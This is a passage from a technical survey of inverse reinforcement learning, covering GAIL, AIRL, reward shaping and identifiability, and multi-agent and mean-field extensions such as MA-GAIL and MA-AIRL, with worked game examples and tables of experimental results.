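The taxi study reduced this ambiguity by restricting the reward to 22 feature weights for over 300,000 road segments, too few to represent most shaping terms. But the analysts chose those features, and we cannot tell from the likelihood whether a reward outside them would be closer to the true one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses causal entropy to select one policy among all those that match the expert's average features.

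### Imitation with a classifier

By 2016 researchers wanted to use these methods on simulated robots with continuous movements, where nobody could compute Z exactly. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that inferring an unrestricted reward and then training a policy on it yields a policy that visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does. A learner could therefore try to match those frequencies directly, without inferring a reward.

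Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, a classifier takes a state and action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that the pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner then adjusts its policy so that its pairs look more like the expert's. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the policy, and does not require computing Z.

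Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Copying worked better than GAIL on one task, moving a robot arm to a target. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as it took to train the expert.

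The classifier does not hold a usable reward once training succeeds. To see why, let p be the frequency of a pair in the expert's data and q its frequency in the learner's. The classifier maximises p log D + q log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives

D = p / (p + q).

When the learner matches the expert, p equals q and D is 0.5 for every pair. The training signal log D − log(1 − D) is then zero everywhere, which is the same uninformative reward that Ng and Russell warned about in 2000. The classifier guides the policy during training, but the expert's reward cannot be recovered from the final classifier.

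### Building the policy into the classifier

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, kept the reward by fixing the classifier's form. The learner's own policy is known, so the classifier does not have to learn the probability q(τ) with which that policy produces a path. They insert it directly:

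D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)).

The classifier only has to learn R and Z. For the best classifier, exp(R(τ)) / Z equals the probability of τ under the expert, regardless of the learner's policy.

They proved that training this classifier follows the same gradient as maximum-entropy inference. The learned Z also matches an estimate from sampled paths, in which each path contributes exp(R(τ)) divided by the probability of sampling it. This estimate is unreliable if the learner rarely produces high-reward paths, so the method adds the demonstrations to the sample.

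Whole paths vary a great deal, however, and Fu and colleagues found that the method learned poorly in practice. Given 50 demonstrations of a four-legged robot known as the ant, it scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, classifies one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere. But here that means exp(f(s, a)) = π(a | s), and π is now the expert's policy. Substituting the maximum-entropy formula for π gives

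f(s, a) = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This difference is the advantage, which measures how action a compares with the value of the state. So f keeps information about the expert even though the classifier's output does not. The learner's training signal, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), which is a reward plus the entropy bonus.

Kang points out that the advantage contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities. An analyst with a complete table of those probabilities could compute the advantage by taking their logarithms, without training the classifier. AIRL is useful when there are too many states for such a table, but it does not resolve the reward ambiguity.

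### Separating the reward from the potential

If each action has a certain outcome T(s, a), the advantage is

r(s, a) + γV(T(s, a)) − V(s),

which is the ground-truth reward shaped with V as the potential, so it can fail when actions start leading elsewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h is meant to settle on V and so absorb the shaping.

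The split is useful only if g is restricted. If g can depend on the action, then for any h, setting g(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γh(T(s, a)) + h(s) reproduces the advantage exactly. Letting g depend only on the state prevents this, because a potential that differs between the states an agent can reach from s adds different amounts to different actions, and a state-only g cannot cancel those differences.

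Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the ground-truth reward plus a constant, and h equals V plus a constant, under three conditions:

1. The ground-truth reward depends only on the current state.
2. Every action has a certain outcome.
3. All states are linked.

Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. The theorem also assumes that training has reached its exact optimum, so that f equals the advantage on every possible move.

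For the proof, let d(s) be the error h(s) − V(s) and e(s) the error g(s) − r(s). Since f equals the advantage,

e(s) − d(s) + γd(s′) = 0

for every possible move from s to s′. If s leads to both x and y, subtracting one equation from the other gives d(x) = d(y). Following the links from state to state, d must be the same number c everywhere, and then e(s) = (1 − γ)c everywhere.

The first condition excludes many ordinary motives. A taxi driver's dislike of left turns concerns a move rather than a place, so g(s) cannot represent it unless the analyst redefines the state to include the last turn. The problem is worse in matrix games, which have only one state, so a state-only reward would give every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma the same payoff.

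Deterministic transitions matter because they turn a condition on the average error across next states into a condition on the error at each state. Suppose one action always leads from s to x, and another leads to y or z with equal probability. If the error d is 5 at x, 0 at y and 10 at z, both actions have an average error of 5, so the expert's behaviour does not reveal that the potential is wrong. Random transitions also create a mismatch within the method, because f depends on which next state occurs and the advantage does not. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

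Their second theorem, which does not require deterministic transitions, states that a recovered state-only reward gives the right policy under any transitions, as long as the states in the original environment are linked. Its proof assumes that all states reachable from s must have equal potentials, but the example with x, y and z shows that equal average potentials are enough.

### Unlinked states in the Go/Wait game

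The two-step game from the previous section meets the first two conditions but not the third. Its two players can be treated as one agent that picks the joint action and receives rewards of 0 in s₀, 10 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. The states s₁ and s₂ are linked, because s₀ leads to both. But no state leads to s₀, and s₁ and s₂ lead only to the end, so neither s₀ nor the end has a link to any other state.

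At γ = 0.9, (Go, Go) is worth 9 and any other joint action is worth 1.8, so their advantages differ by 7.2. In AIRL's terms, g(s₀) and h(s₀) cancel from this difference, which leaves

0.9 × [h(s₁) − h(s₂)] = 7.2,

so h(s₁) − h(s₂) = 8. There is nothing to decide in s₁ or s₂, so the advantage there is zero. With h set to 0 at the end, this makes g(s₁) equal to h(s₁) and g(s₂) equal to h(s₂). AIRL therefore recovers the correct difference of 8 between the two rewards.

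The method does not recover the level of g(s₁) and g(s₂), because adding the same number to both fits equally well once h changes to match, and g(s₀) can be anything. Rewards of 0, 0 and −8 for s₀, s₁ and s₂, under which the players are avoiding a penalty, explain the behaviour exactly as well as rewards of 0, 10 and 2, under which they are seeking a prize.

Either version still works when (Go, Go) and the other joint actions swap destinations, the change that made the stored state-action reward fail earlier. But the two versions lead to different choices if s₁ becomes unreachable and the players can quit from s₀ instead of going to s₂. Under the ground-truth reward, s₂ is worth 1.8 and quitting is worth 0, so they should go to s₂. Under the other version, s₂ is worth −7.2, so they should quit.

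Even estimating the difference of 8 depends on rare events. At temperature 1, each joint action other than (Go, Go) occurs about once for every 1,340 times the players choose (Go, Go). A thousand recordings would contain about two mistakes in all, too few for a precise estimate.

If all the states were linked, only a single constant would remain. This constant is harmless when the process never ends, because it raises every policy's value equally. But if the agent can end an episode early and the constant applies only until then, the constant can change whether the agent prefers to finish or keep going.

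### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward was 1 for acting in one state. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but learned a shaped reward when g also depended on the action. The transitions were random, so the theorem's second condition did not hold. But with four actions in each of 16 states, an error in the potential must satisfy 48 equations, and when the transition probabilities are drawn at random, usually only a constant satisfies them all.

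Two larger tests changed the environment after the reward had been learned. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the experimenters then moved a wall so that the route went round the other side. In the second, they disabled and shrank two of the ant's front legs, so it had to move forwards in a new way. For each method that learned a reward, they trained a new policy on that reward in the changed environment. GAIL has no such reward, so they reused its policy unchanged. The scores are average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

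| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, g depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-path method of Finn and colleagues, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-path method, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy moved unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the ground-truth reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

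In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as training on the ground-truth reward. The other learned rewards encouraged the point to follow its old route into the wall. With state-only AIRL, the ant learned to turn round and crawl with its back legs, but its score was only about 41% of that achieved with the ground-truth reward. None of the other methods got it to move forwards.

The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative because it shows that restricting g improved transfer. The whole-path method also had a state-only version, but it had already failed to learn the original tasks, so its scores provide little evidence about transfer. A good score in one changed environment does not show that the reward is right in others, as the two versions of the Go/Wait reward illustrate.

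Restricting g can also make imitation worse. In tests where the environment did not change, the unrestricted version of AIRL performed about as well as GAIL. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the unrestricted version scored 1,840, close to the expert's 1,811, but the state-only version scored 892.

The classifier is trained mostly on the learner's latest behaviour, so it can stop penalising mistakes the learner made earlier. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward may then make those mistakes. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the classifier on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

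### When the learned reward transfers

Later work has mostly revised the condition on links. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies cases in which all states are linked but AIRL still cannot determine the potential. It replaces the condition on links with the requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states and I is the identity matrix. This means that only a constant potential equals its own average over the next states at every state.

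*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the original condition is too restrictive and hard to check, and that the rank condition holds as the number of states grows. Its argument uses the theory of large random matrices. The argument is consistent with the success in random 16-state environments, but a maze or a road network has far more structure than a random matrix.

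The rank condition is also not enough without further assumptions about the actions. A process with only one action in each state can satisfy it, but an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward. The available actions must lead to states different enough that the average potential after each action is the same only when the potential is constant. Kang calls this a completeness condition and notes that AIRL cannot enforce it.

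How much of the reward must be recovered depends on how much the environment will change. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to environments with slightly different transitions. For arbitrary changes in the transitions, its guarantee requires at least two experts who share the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments.

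## Maximum-entropy inference extended to Markov games, 2010 to 2019

For a single agent, maximum-entropy inference gives exactly one prediction of behaviour for each reward, so the analyst can compute how likely the demonstrations are under that reward. This method does not carry over directly to games, because the same rewards can have several equilibria.

An analyst can avoid the problem by treating the other agents as part of the environment and inferring one agent's reward at a time. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, consider this acceptable for a stock market with many traders, whose individual effects largely cancel out. When a few large traders dominate the market, each responds to the others, so the analyst needs a model of the game.

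### Early methods and their assumptions

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues assumed in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that a central controller chooses every agent's actions to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. The group can then be treated as a single agent, so Ng and Russell's inequalities apply with small changes. They tested the method on four simulated traffic signals. Each signal has 81 possible states, depending on how heavy the traffic is in each direction, so the four together have about 43 million. To keep the problem manageable, they gave the signals equal weights and solved a separate program for each.

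With more examples, the learned controller at first agreed more often with the hand-written rules it observed. After about 8,000 examples it began to depart from them, which Natarajan and colleagues attribute to its managing traffic better than the rules did. This suggests that the rules were not optimal under the inferred reward, and that the reward therefore did not fully explain them.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, dropped the controller and studied two players with opposite interests. All equilibria of such a game have the same value. Lin et al. also assume that the game has only one equilibrium and that the analyst knows both players' complete policies. The rewards that make those policies an equilibrium satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and the method picks the reward function most probable under a Gaussian prior,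 which describes the analyst's initial beliefs.

The inferred reward depends heavily on the prior. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequalities, so a prior centred on zero would select it. In a simplified soccer game, players who used rewards inferred with the weakest priors had no chance of winning. With the strongest priors, the inferred rewards were about as good as the ground truth. The prior's assumptions about which rewards vary together mattered more than its average values.

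Outside zero-sum games, the analyst also has to know which kind of equilibrium the players are in. Lin and colleagues (2018) give separate methods for five kinds, including the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value and the "coordination equilibrium", in which each player gets its best possible outcome. They point out that the analyst cannot tell which kind applies from the players' actions.

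In their Stag Hunt example, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 1. Both hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, but an analyst who sees it and assumes it is a coordination equilibrium will conclude that no outcome is better for either hunter, when both would prefer to hunt stag together.

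### Maximum entropy with correlated equilibria

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, extended maximum-entropy inference to one-step games. They assume that each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. For drivers choosing routes, the features might be travel time, distance and the number of junctions.

Their substitute for optimality is regret, the most that a player could gain on average by following a rule such as "whenever the signal recommends the motorway, take the back road instead". They look for a prediction whose regret is no higher than the demonstrators', and require this for every possible w, since they do not know the true one. Many predictions may qualify, so they choose the one with the highest entropy. Its formula is

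P(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f regret_f(a | θ_f)),

where f runs over the rules for deviating and regret_f is what a player would gain by applying rule f to joint action a. A joint action is therefore less likely if the players would gain by departing from it.

The method learns a separate set of weights θ_f for each rule, so it does not yield a single reward. Waugh and colleagues say they aim to estimate behaviour, which they call the only observable quantity. The method needs little data to do this. In the first version of the work, Waugh and colleagues (2011) report that it predicted behaviour very well from observations of 0.1% of the game.

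*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) solved the forward problem of predicting play from known rewards in games with many steps. It chooses the correlated equilibrium with the highest causal entropy. The paper illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers each choose to stay on course or swerve. Each gets 0 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

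In one correlated equilibrium, the first driver always swerves and the second never does. In another, a signal picks among the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives all four outcomes, including the crash, a probability of one quarter. It is a safe prediction because it never gives zero probability to an outcome that another equilibrium allows. But if the drivers have a working signal, it greatly overestimates how often they crash.

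### Why Nash equilibrium fits badly with maximum entropy

Nash equilibrium causes two difficulties for maximum-entropy inference. The first is that it assumes players make no mistakes, as in the centipede game, so a single mistake in the demonstrations gives the true reward a likelihood of zero.

The second concerns uniqueness. A single agent's optimal policies form a convex set, so any average of two is also optimal, and exactly one policy in the set has the highest entropy. Nash equilibria need not form a convex set, so more than one may have the highest entropy. In the matching game, it is an equilibrium for both agents to play A, and also for both to choose by tossing a coin. Halfway between these, each agent plays A three quarters of the time, which is not an equilibrium because either agent would do better by always playing A.

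Choosing the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium would not help either. In the matching game, under the demonstrators' true reward, each player in that equilibrium chooses by coin toss. The predicted rate of matching is therefore only one half, even if the demonstrators always play A.

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) met this problem when they extended GAIL to games in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, MA-GAIL, starts by comparing agent i's expert policy with alternatives while holding the other experts' policies fixed. A good reward for agent i makes the expert policy earn more than the alternatives, counting an entropy bonus. The theory assumes that each set of inferred rewards has a unique solution, because the Nash set may not be convex.

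To turn this into an algorithm, Song and colleagues made two more changes. Each learner practises with the other learners instead of the experts, because training uses recordings of the experts and not their policies. They also dropped the entropy bonus from the theory, since its size can depend on whom the agent is playing with. The resulting algorithm trains one classifier per agent to distinguish that agent's behaviour from the corresponding expert's. If the agents are known to share a reward, a single classifier can be used for all of them. There is a separate version for zero-sum games.

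MA-GAIL imitated experts well. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to go to, the version with a shared classifier reached expert level with 200 demonstrations, while supervised copying of the experts' actions fell well short even with 400. In another test, simulated two-legged robots learned from ten demonstrations on smooth ground with heavier weights, then had to carry a plank over bumpy ground. Robots trained with MA-GAIL failed 26.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for supervised copying. But, as with GAIL, each classifier's output approaches 0.5 when imitation succeeds, which leaves no usable reward.

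### An equilibrium built from noisy replies

Yu and colleagues wanted to recover the reward, as AIRL does for one agent. Their multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL) was the first maximum-entropy method for inferring rewards in large Markov games that did not require the transition probabilities.

"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2019) extends maximum-entropy inference to Markov games. This first requires an equilibrium concept that gives every joint action a definite probability. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) allows for players' mistakes, but a game may have more than one, so the paper replaces it with logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

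For a one-step game, start with any joint action and let the agents revise their choices in turn. When agent i's turn comes, it sees what the others are currently playing and draws a new action with probability

Pᵢ(aᵢ | others' actions) = exp(rᵢ(aᵢ, others' actions) / λ) / Σ_b exp(rᵢ(b, others' actions) / λ).

The next agent then does the same, and repeating this process indefinitely produces a Markov chain over joint actions. The agents can move from any joint action to any other, so the long-run frequencies of joint actions, which are the LSBRE, do not depend on the starting joint action.

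In the matching game at a temperature of 2, an agent matches the other's current action 99.3% of the time. The table compares the resulting LSBRE with two of the three QRE at the same temperature. (In the third, both agents usually play B.)

| Joint action | QRE, mostly A | QRE, coin toss | LSBRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 98.6% | 25% | 49.7% |
| First plays A, second plays B | 0.7% | 25% | 0.3% |
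| First plays B, second plays A | 0.7% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Both play B | less than 0.1% | 25% | 49.7% |

Under LSBRE, each agent plays A half the time, yet their actions almost always match. Agents cannot match this often without a shared signal, as in a correlated equilibrium.

LSBRE gives one prediction where QRE gives three, but it cannot represent conventions. Suppose two agents always play A just because they started that way. LSBRE predicts that they will play A and B equally often if the two actions are equally good, so when it is fitted by joint likelihood, it can explain their behaviour only by giving A a higher reward.

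### When the replies are compatible

The reply rules are compatible if they are all conditional distributions of a single joint distribution. This is always true when the agents share a reward r. Their LSBRE then gives each joint action a probability proportional to exp(r(a) / λ), and the chain is a Gibbs sampler, which draws from a joint distribution by updating one variable at a time.

The agents need not share a reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting gains an agent 1 if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects. A single score for each outcome reproduces these gains for both agents if it is 0 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does, and 3 when both defect. At a temperature of 1, each outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Both agents defect 76% of the time, and each agent cooperates 14% of the time, close to the 13% under QRE.

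In a variant of the matching game, the first agent receives 10 for a match and the second receives 10 for a mismatch. No single score can reproduce both agents' gains, because any switch that raises one agent's reward lowers the other's. At a temperature of 2, the agent that revised its action last gets the outcome it wants 99.3% of the time. If the agents always revise in the same order and we record the outcome after each full round, whichever agent revises last therefore wins almost every time. Under QRE, each agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability and wins half the time.

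Yu and colleagues recognise that reply rules may be incompatible. They cite work on dependency networks, models made up of separately estimated conditional probabilities, to argue that the inconsistency is small when the rules come from a large dataset. This argument works for rules that an analyst estimates from data with one underlying joint distribution, since more data brings the estimates closer to agreement. It does not help in the mismatching game, because the agents' true rewards make the rules conflict.

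### Working back from the last step

For a game with many steps, Yu and colleagues start at the end. On the last step, agent i's action value is its immediate reward, so each state is a one-step game with its own chain. Once they have the frequencies for that step, they can compute action values for the step before:

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [entropy of agent i's next choice + average of its next Qᵢ].

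They run a chain in each state with these values in place of the rewards, and repeat until they reach the first step.

In the Go/Wait game, the players share a reward and make only one decision. The chain therefore converges to the same frequencies as those of a single agent choosing the joint action, with (Go, Go) occurring about 99.8% of the time at temperature 1.

The paper's first theorem connects this construction to maximum causal entropy. Fix how often the other agents take each joint action in each state, and let agent i choose its reply. At temperature 1, the reply rule that maximises the average of

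Σₜ [rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − log πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ | others' actions, sₜ)]

is the rule used to build the LSBRE. The first term is the reward and the second is the entropy bonus. The proof solves the last step first, where the best rule is the exponential formula, and then works backwards in the same way. Each agent therefore faces the one-agent problem from the previous section, except that it also sees the others' current actions before choosing its own.

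### Replacing the joint likelihood

The next step is to find the rewards that make the demonstrations most likely. The joint likelihood requires the probability of each recorded joint action under the LSBRE. These probabilities are the chain's long-run frequencies, which generally have no formula. Even with compatible replies, computing them exactly requires a sum over every joint action, and ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions per state.

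Yu and colleagues use the pseudolikelihood instead, an idea that the statistician Julian Besag published in 1975. They multiply together each agent's probability of taking its recorded action, given the actions the others took:

Π_i πᵢ(aᵢ | others' actions, s).

Once the action values are known, each factor needs a sum over only one agent's actions. For ten agents with five actions each, that is ten sums of five terms.

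Their second theorem states that, as the number of demonstrations grows, with probability approaching 1 the gradient of the pseudolikelihood is zero at a point that approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood. The proof checks that the true rewards satisfy this zero-gradient condition. Under those rewards, each agent's predicted replies should match its replies in the data, so the gradient averages to zero.

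That step works only if the replies are compatible. Suppose the data for the mismatching game come from the chain in which the second agent revises last. The first agent would then fail to match 99.3% of the time, although it wants to match, and the pseudolikelihood would be highest for a reward under which it wants to mismatch.

The theorem does not make the reward unique, even when the replies are compatible. Shaping terms cancel in the reply rule, as they do in QRE, so a reward and its shaped versions have the same pseudolikelihood.

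### One classifier per agent

With many states and unknown transitions, the action values are themselves too costly to compute. Yu and colleagues therefore use AIRL's approach, with a separate classifier for each agent:

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)).

Here qᵢ is the learner's current policy for agent i, and fᵢ is the function the classifier learns. The policy's training signal is again fᵢ(s, a) − log qᵢ(aᵢ | s).

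Before adversarial training, the learners copy the experts' actions by supervised learning, which reduces the exploration they need. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run all the learners' policies together and record the states and actions.
2. Draw samples from these records and from the demonstrations.
3. Update each agent's classifier so that it separates the two sets better.
4. Update each agent's policy, using either its learned reward or the training signal above.

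As in AIRL, fᵢ has two parts:

fᵢ(s, a, s′) = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s).

The algorithm returns gᵢ as agent i's reward, and hᵢ is meant to absorb the shaping.

### Theory and implementation

In the theory, each agent responds to the others' current actions, but the implemented policies qᵢ(aᵢ | s) depend only on the state, so the learners choose independently. In the matching game, two such learners cannot reproduce the LSBRE in the table. If each plays A half the time, they match 50% of the time instead of 99.3%.

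Demonstrators who act simultaneously usually choose independently too, so the learners can match them. But this creates a different problem. When the match is exact, it follows, as in AIRL, that

fᵢ(s, a) = log πᵢ(aᵢ | s),

where πᵢ is the expert's policy. The right side does not depend on the others' actions, so at this optimum fᵢ cannot show how agent i's reward depends on them.

Suppose two agents play the QRE of a Prisoner's Dilemma at temperature 1. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating if the other agent cooperates and 2 more if the other agent defects. The learned f makes defecting worth 1.87 more in both cases, which is the average of the two gains weighted by how often the other agent cooperates and defects. With this f, the analyst can predict how the agents will play against each other, but not how either would respond to a partner who cooperated more often.

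The paper is also inconsistent about the classifier's input. The derivation uses the joint action, but in the printed algorithm the classifier and its reward g use only agent i's own action. Such a reward cannot represent the payoffs of a one-step Prisoner's Dilemma. This limitation matters less in tasks where the reward depends mostly on the agents' positions, which the state includes.

### Does the split remove the ambiguity?

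Yu and colleagues present the split into g and h as a way to solve reward ambiguity, but they describe its purpose more cautiously as mitigating the effect of shaping and making the learned reward correlate better with the ground truth. They do not prove that g recovers the ground-truth reward.

AIRL's theorem for one agent does not fill the gap, because it requires a reward that depends on the state alone, and MA-AIRL lets g depend on actions. Suppose that each joint action leads to a certain next state T(s, a). Choose any function k of the state and define

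gᵢ′(s, a) = gᵢ(s, a) + γk(T(s, a)) − k(s) and hᵢ′(s) = hᵢ(s) − k(s).

On every recorded step, s′ equals T(s, a), so the terms in k cancel and fᵢ does not change. The classifier therefore gives the same output for both versions, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

In the Go/Wait game, for example, MA-AIRL could return either the original reward or the shaped reward that led to the wrong action when (Go, Go) and the other joint actions swapped destinations.

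If g depends on the agent's own action but not on the other agents' actions, as in the printed algorithm, it cannot represent that shaped reward, because (Go, Go) and (Go, Wait) would need different values. It can still represent shaping based on anything the agent alone controls. For an agent moving freely on a plane, the current state and its own action determine its next position, so its g can include shaping from a potential that depends on that position, such as its distance from a landmark.

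Random transitions do not solve the problem either, because setting h to zero and g to log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the classifier its best possible f whatever the transitions are. The "reward" is then just the logarithm of the expert's policy. Which reward training finds depends on the networks' starting values, the course of training, and a penalty that Yu and colleagues place on large reward parameters, none of which specifically favours the ground truth.

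The argument that shaping leaves the equilibrium unchanged contains a smaller error. The paper compares only average rewards and states that no agent can do better than its LSBRE policy. But an agent that sometimes cooperates by mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma would earn more by always defecting. The conclusion holds once the comparison includes the entropy bonus.

### The 2019 experiments

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three tasks with simple agents on a simulated plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. In competitive keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark, and an adversary that isn't told which landmark is the target tries to stop it.

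They trained expert agents on the ground-truth rewards and recorded 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL learned from these demonstrations without access to the rewards or information about whether the agents were cooperating. The table gives average returns in the cooperative tasks, where higher is better, and the Pearson correlation between learned and ground-truth rewards, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

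| Measure | Experts | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, return | −43.2 | −52.8 | −47.5 |
| Communication, return | −12.71 | −12.81 | −12.73 |
| Navigation, correlation | n/a | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Communication, correlation | n/a | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-away, average correlation | n/a | 0.445 | 0.694 |

Both methods learned most of the navigation task, in which agents acting at random scored −391, and MA-AIRL roughly halved the gap between MA-GAIL and the experts. In the communication task, both methods performed practically at expert level.

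In keep-away, the experimenters paired each learned policy with an expert opponent. When two experts played each other, the agent seeking the target had a return of −6.80. Replacing that agent with a learned one gave −6.79 for MA-AIRL and −6.98 for MA-GAIL, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3. MA-AIRL did better as the adversary, holding the expert to −7.37, compared with −6.92 for MA-GAIL. Its −7.37 was also lower than the −6.80 against the expert adversary, so MA-AIRL's adversary was effective but did not reproduce the expert's results exactly.

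The correlations favour MA-AIRL more clearly, but the comparison is somewhat unequal because the experimenters used the logarithm of the classifier's output as MA-GAIL's reward, and that output becomes uninformative as imitation improves. In navigation, the correlation between MA-GAIL's reward and the ground truth started high and fell during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This supports building the policy into the classifier, but it is not evidence that h absorbed the shaping.

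MA-AIRL's rewards were less accurate in the competitive task. The correlation between the rankings of learned and ground-truth rewards was 0.907 for the adversary but only 0.534 for the agent seeking the target. The theory is also weakest in games like this one, where opposed interests can make the reply rules incompatible. However, three tasks are too few to show that this incompatibility caused the lower accuracy.

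Yu and colleagues reported no test of the split between g and h. Such a test would have required a version without h, or new agents trained on the learned rewards in a changed environment, as Fu and colleagues had done for AIRL. A version with a state-only g would also have been informative, since the rewards in these tasks depend mainly on positions. MA-AIRL has since become a standard baseline. In *MA-UITD* (2026), it learned only competitive behaviour in a game where two other methods recovered both cooperative and competitive play.

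## Later methods for large populations and recorded data, 2020 to 2026

MA-AIRL trains a classifier and a policy for every agent, which is impractical for a city full of drivers. It also has to run the policies together in the environment during training, which is impossible for animals that an experimenter has only filmed. Later methods drop one of these requirements, and they differ in how they handle reward ambiguity.

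### Games with very large populations

A mean-field game replaces the individual opponents with a summary of the whole population. The mean field μₜ gives the fraction of agents in each state at step t. All agents share one reward function r(s, a, μ), so an agent's reward depends on its own state, its own action and the mean field. A single agent is too small to change μ. If everyone follows the policy π, the next mean field is

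μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* combines this model with noisy play. Its entropy-regularised mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy and a sequence of mean fields. Given the sequence, the policy maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of each choice, and the same sequence results when everyone follows that policy. Each sequence has exactly one best policy, but the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only when λ is large compared with the rewards.

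The Left-Right game is a simple example. Everyone starts in the centre, moves left or right, and then loses an amount equal to the fraction of the population on the same side. At the Nash equilibrium, half go each way. If moving left carries an extra penalty of 1, everyone moves right and loses 1. Nobody gains by switching, because an agent moving left alone would also lose 1. The average loss would fall to 0.875 if a quarter of the agents moved left, but those agents would lose 1.25 each while the rest lost 0.75, so the agents on the left would switch.

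The first inverse method for mean-field games, from 2018, treated the population as one decision-maker that maximises the average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this works only if the agents cooperate fully. In Left-Right with the charge, the population has an average loss of 1 when 0.875 is available. The 2018 method would treat this behaviour as optimal for the population and so infer the wrong reward. Their method, MFIRL, infers the reward of an individual who responds to the observed mean field. It assumes that agents make no mistakes and has no potential function.

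### A potential that depends on the population

The 2021 method, MF-AIRL, estimates the mean field at each step by counting how many demonstrations are in each state. With the mean field fixed, the problem involves only one representative agent, and an AIRL-style classifier can learn

f = r(s, a, μ) + g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ),

where μ′ is the next mean field and g is the learned potential. There is no discount factor because the game lasts a fixed number of steps.

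The paper's theorem extends the shaping result for Markov games to mean-field games. Adding g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ) to the reward leaves the equilibria unchanged, with or without the entropy bonus. Any added term not of this form changes the equilibria of at least one mean-field game.

A potential that depends only on the state misses part of this ambiguity. Suppose g is −10 times the fraction of the population in the agent's state, and an agent stays on the left while that fraction rises from 30% to 60%. The shaping term is −6 − (−3) = −3. A state-only potential adds h(left) − h(left) = 0, so the −3 would remain in the learned reward as a penalty for growing crowds, which the agents' true reward may not include. More generally, AIRL's potential is meant to converge to the value function, and in a mean-field game the value of a state depends on how much of the population is there.

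Both halves of the theorem need a correction. Invariance requires the potential to have the same value in every state where an agent can finish, much as in the single-agent case. In Left-Right, a potential of −1 on the left and 0 elsewhere produces the penalty of 1 for moving left, which makes every agent move right.

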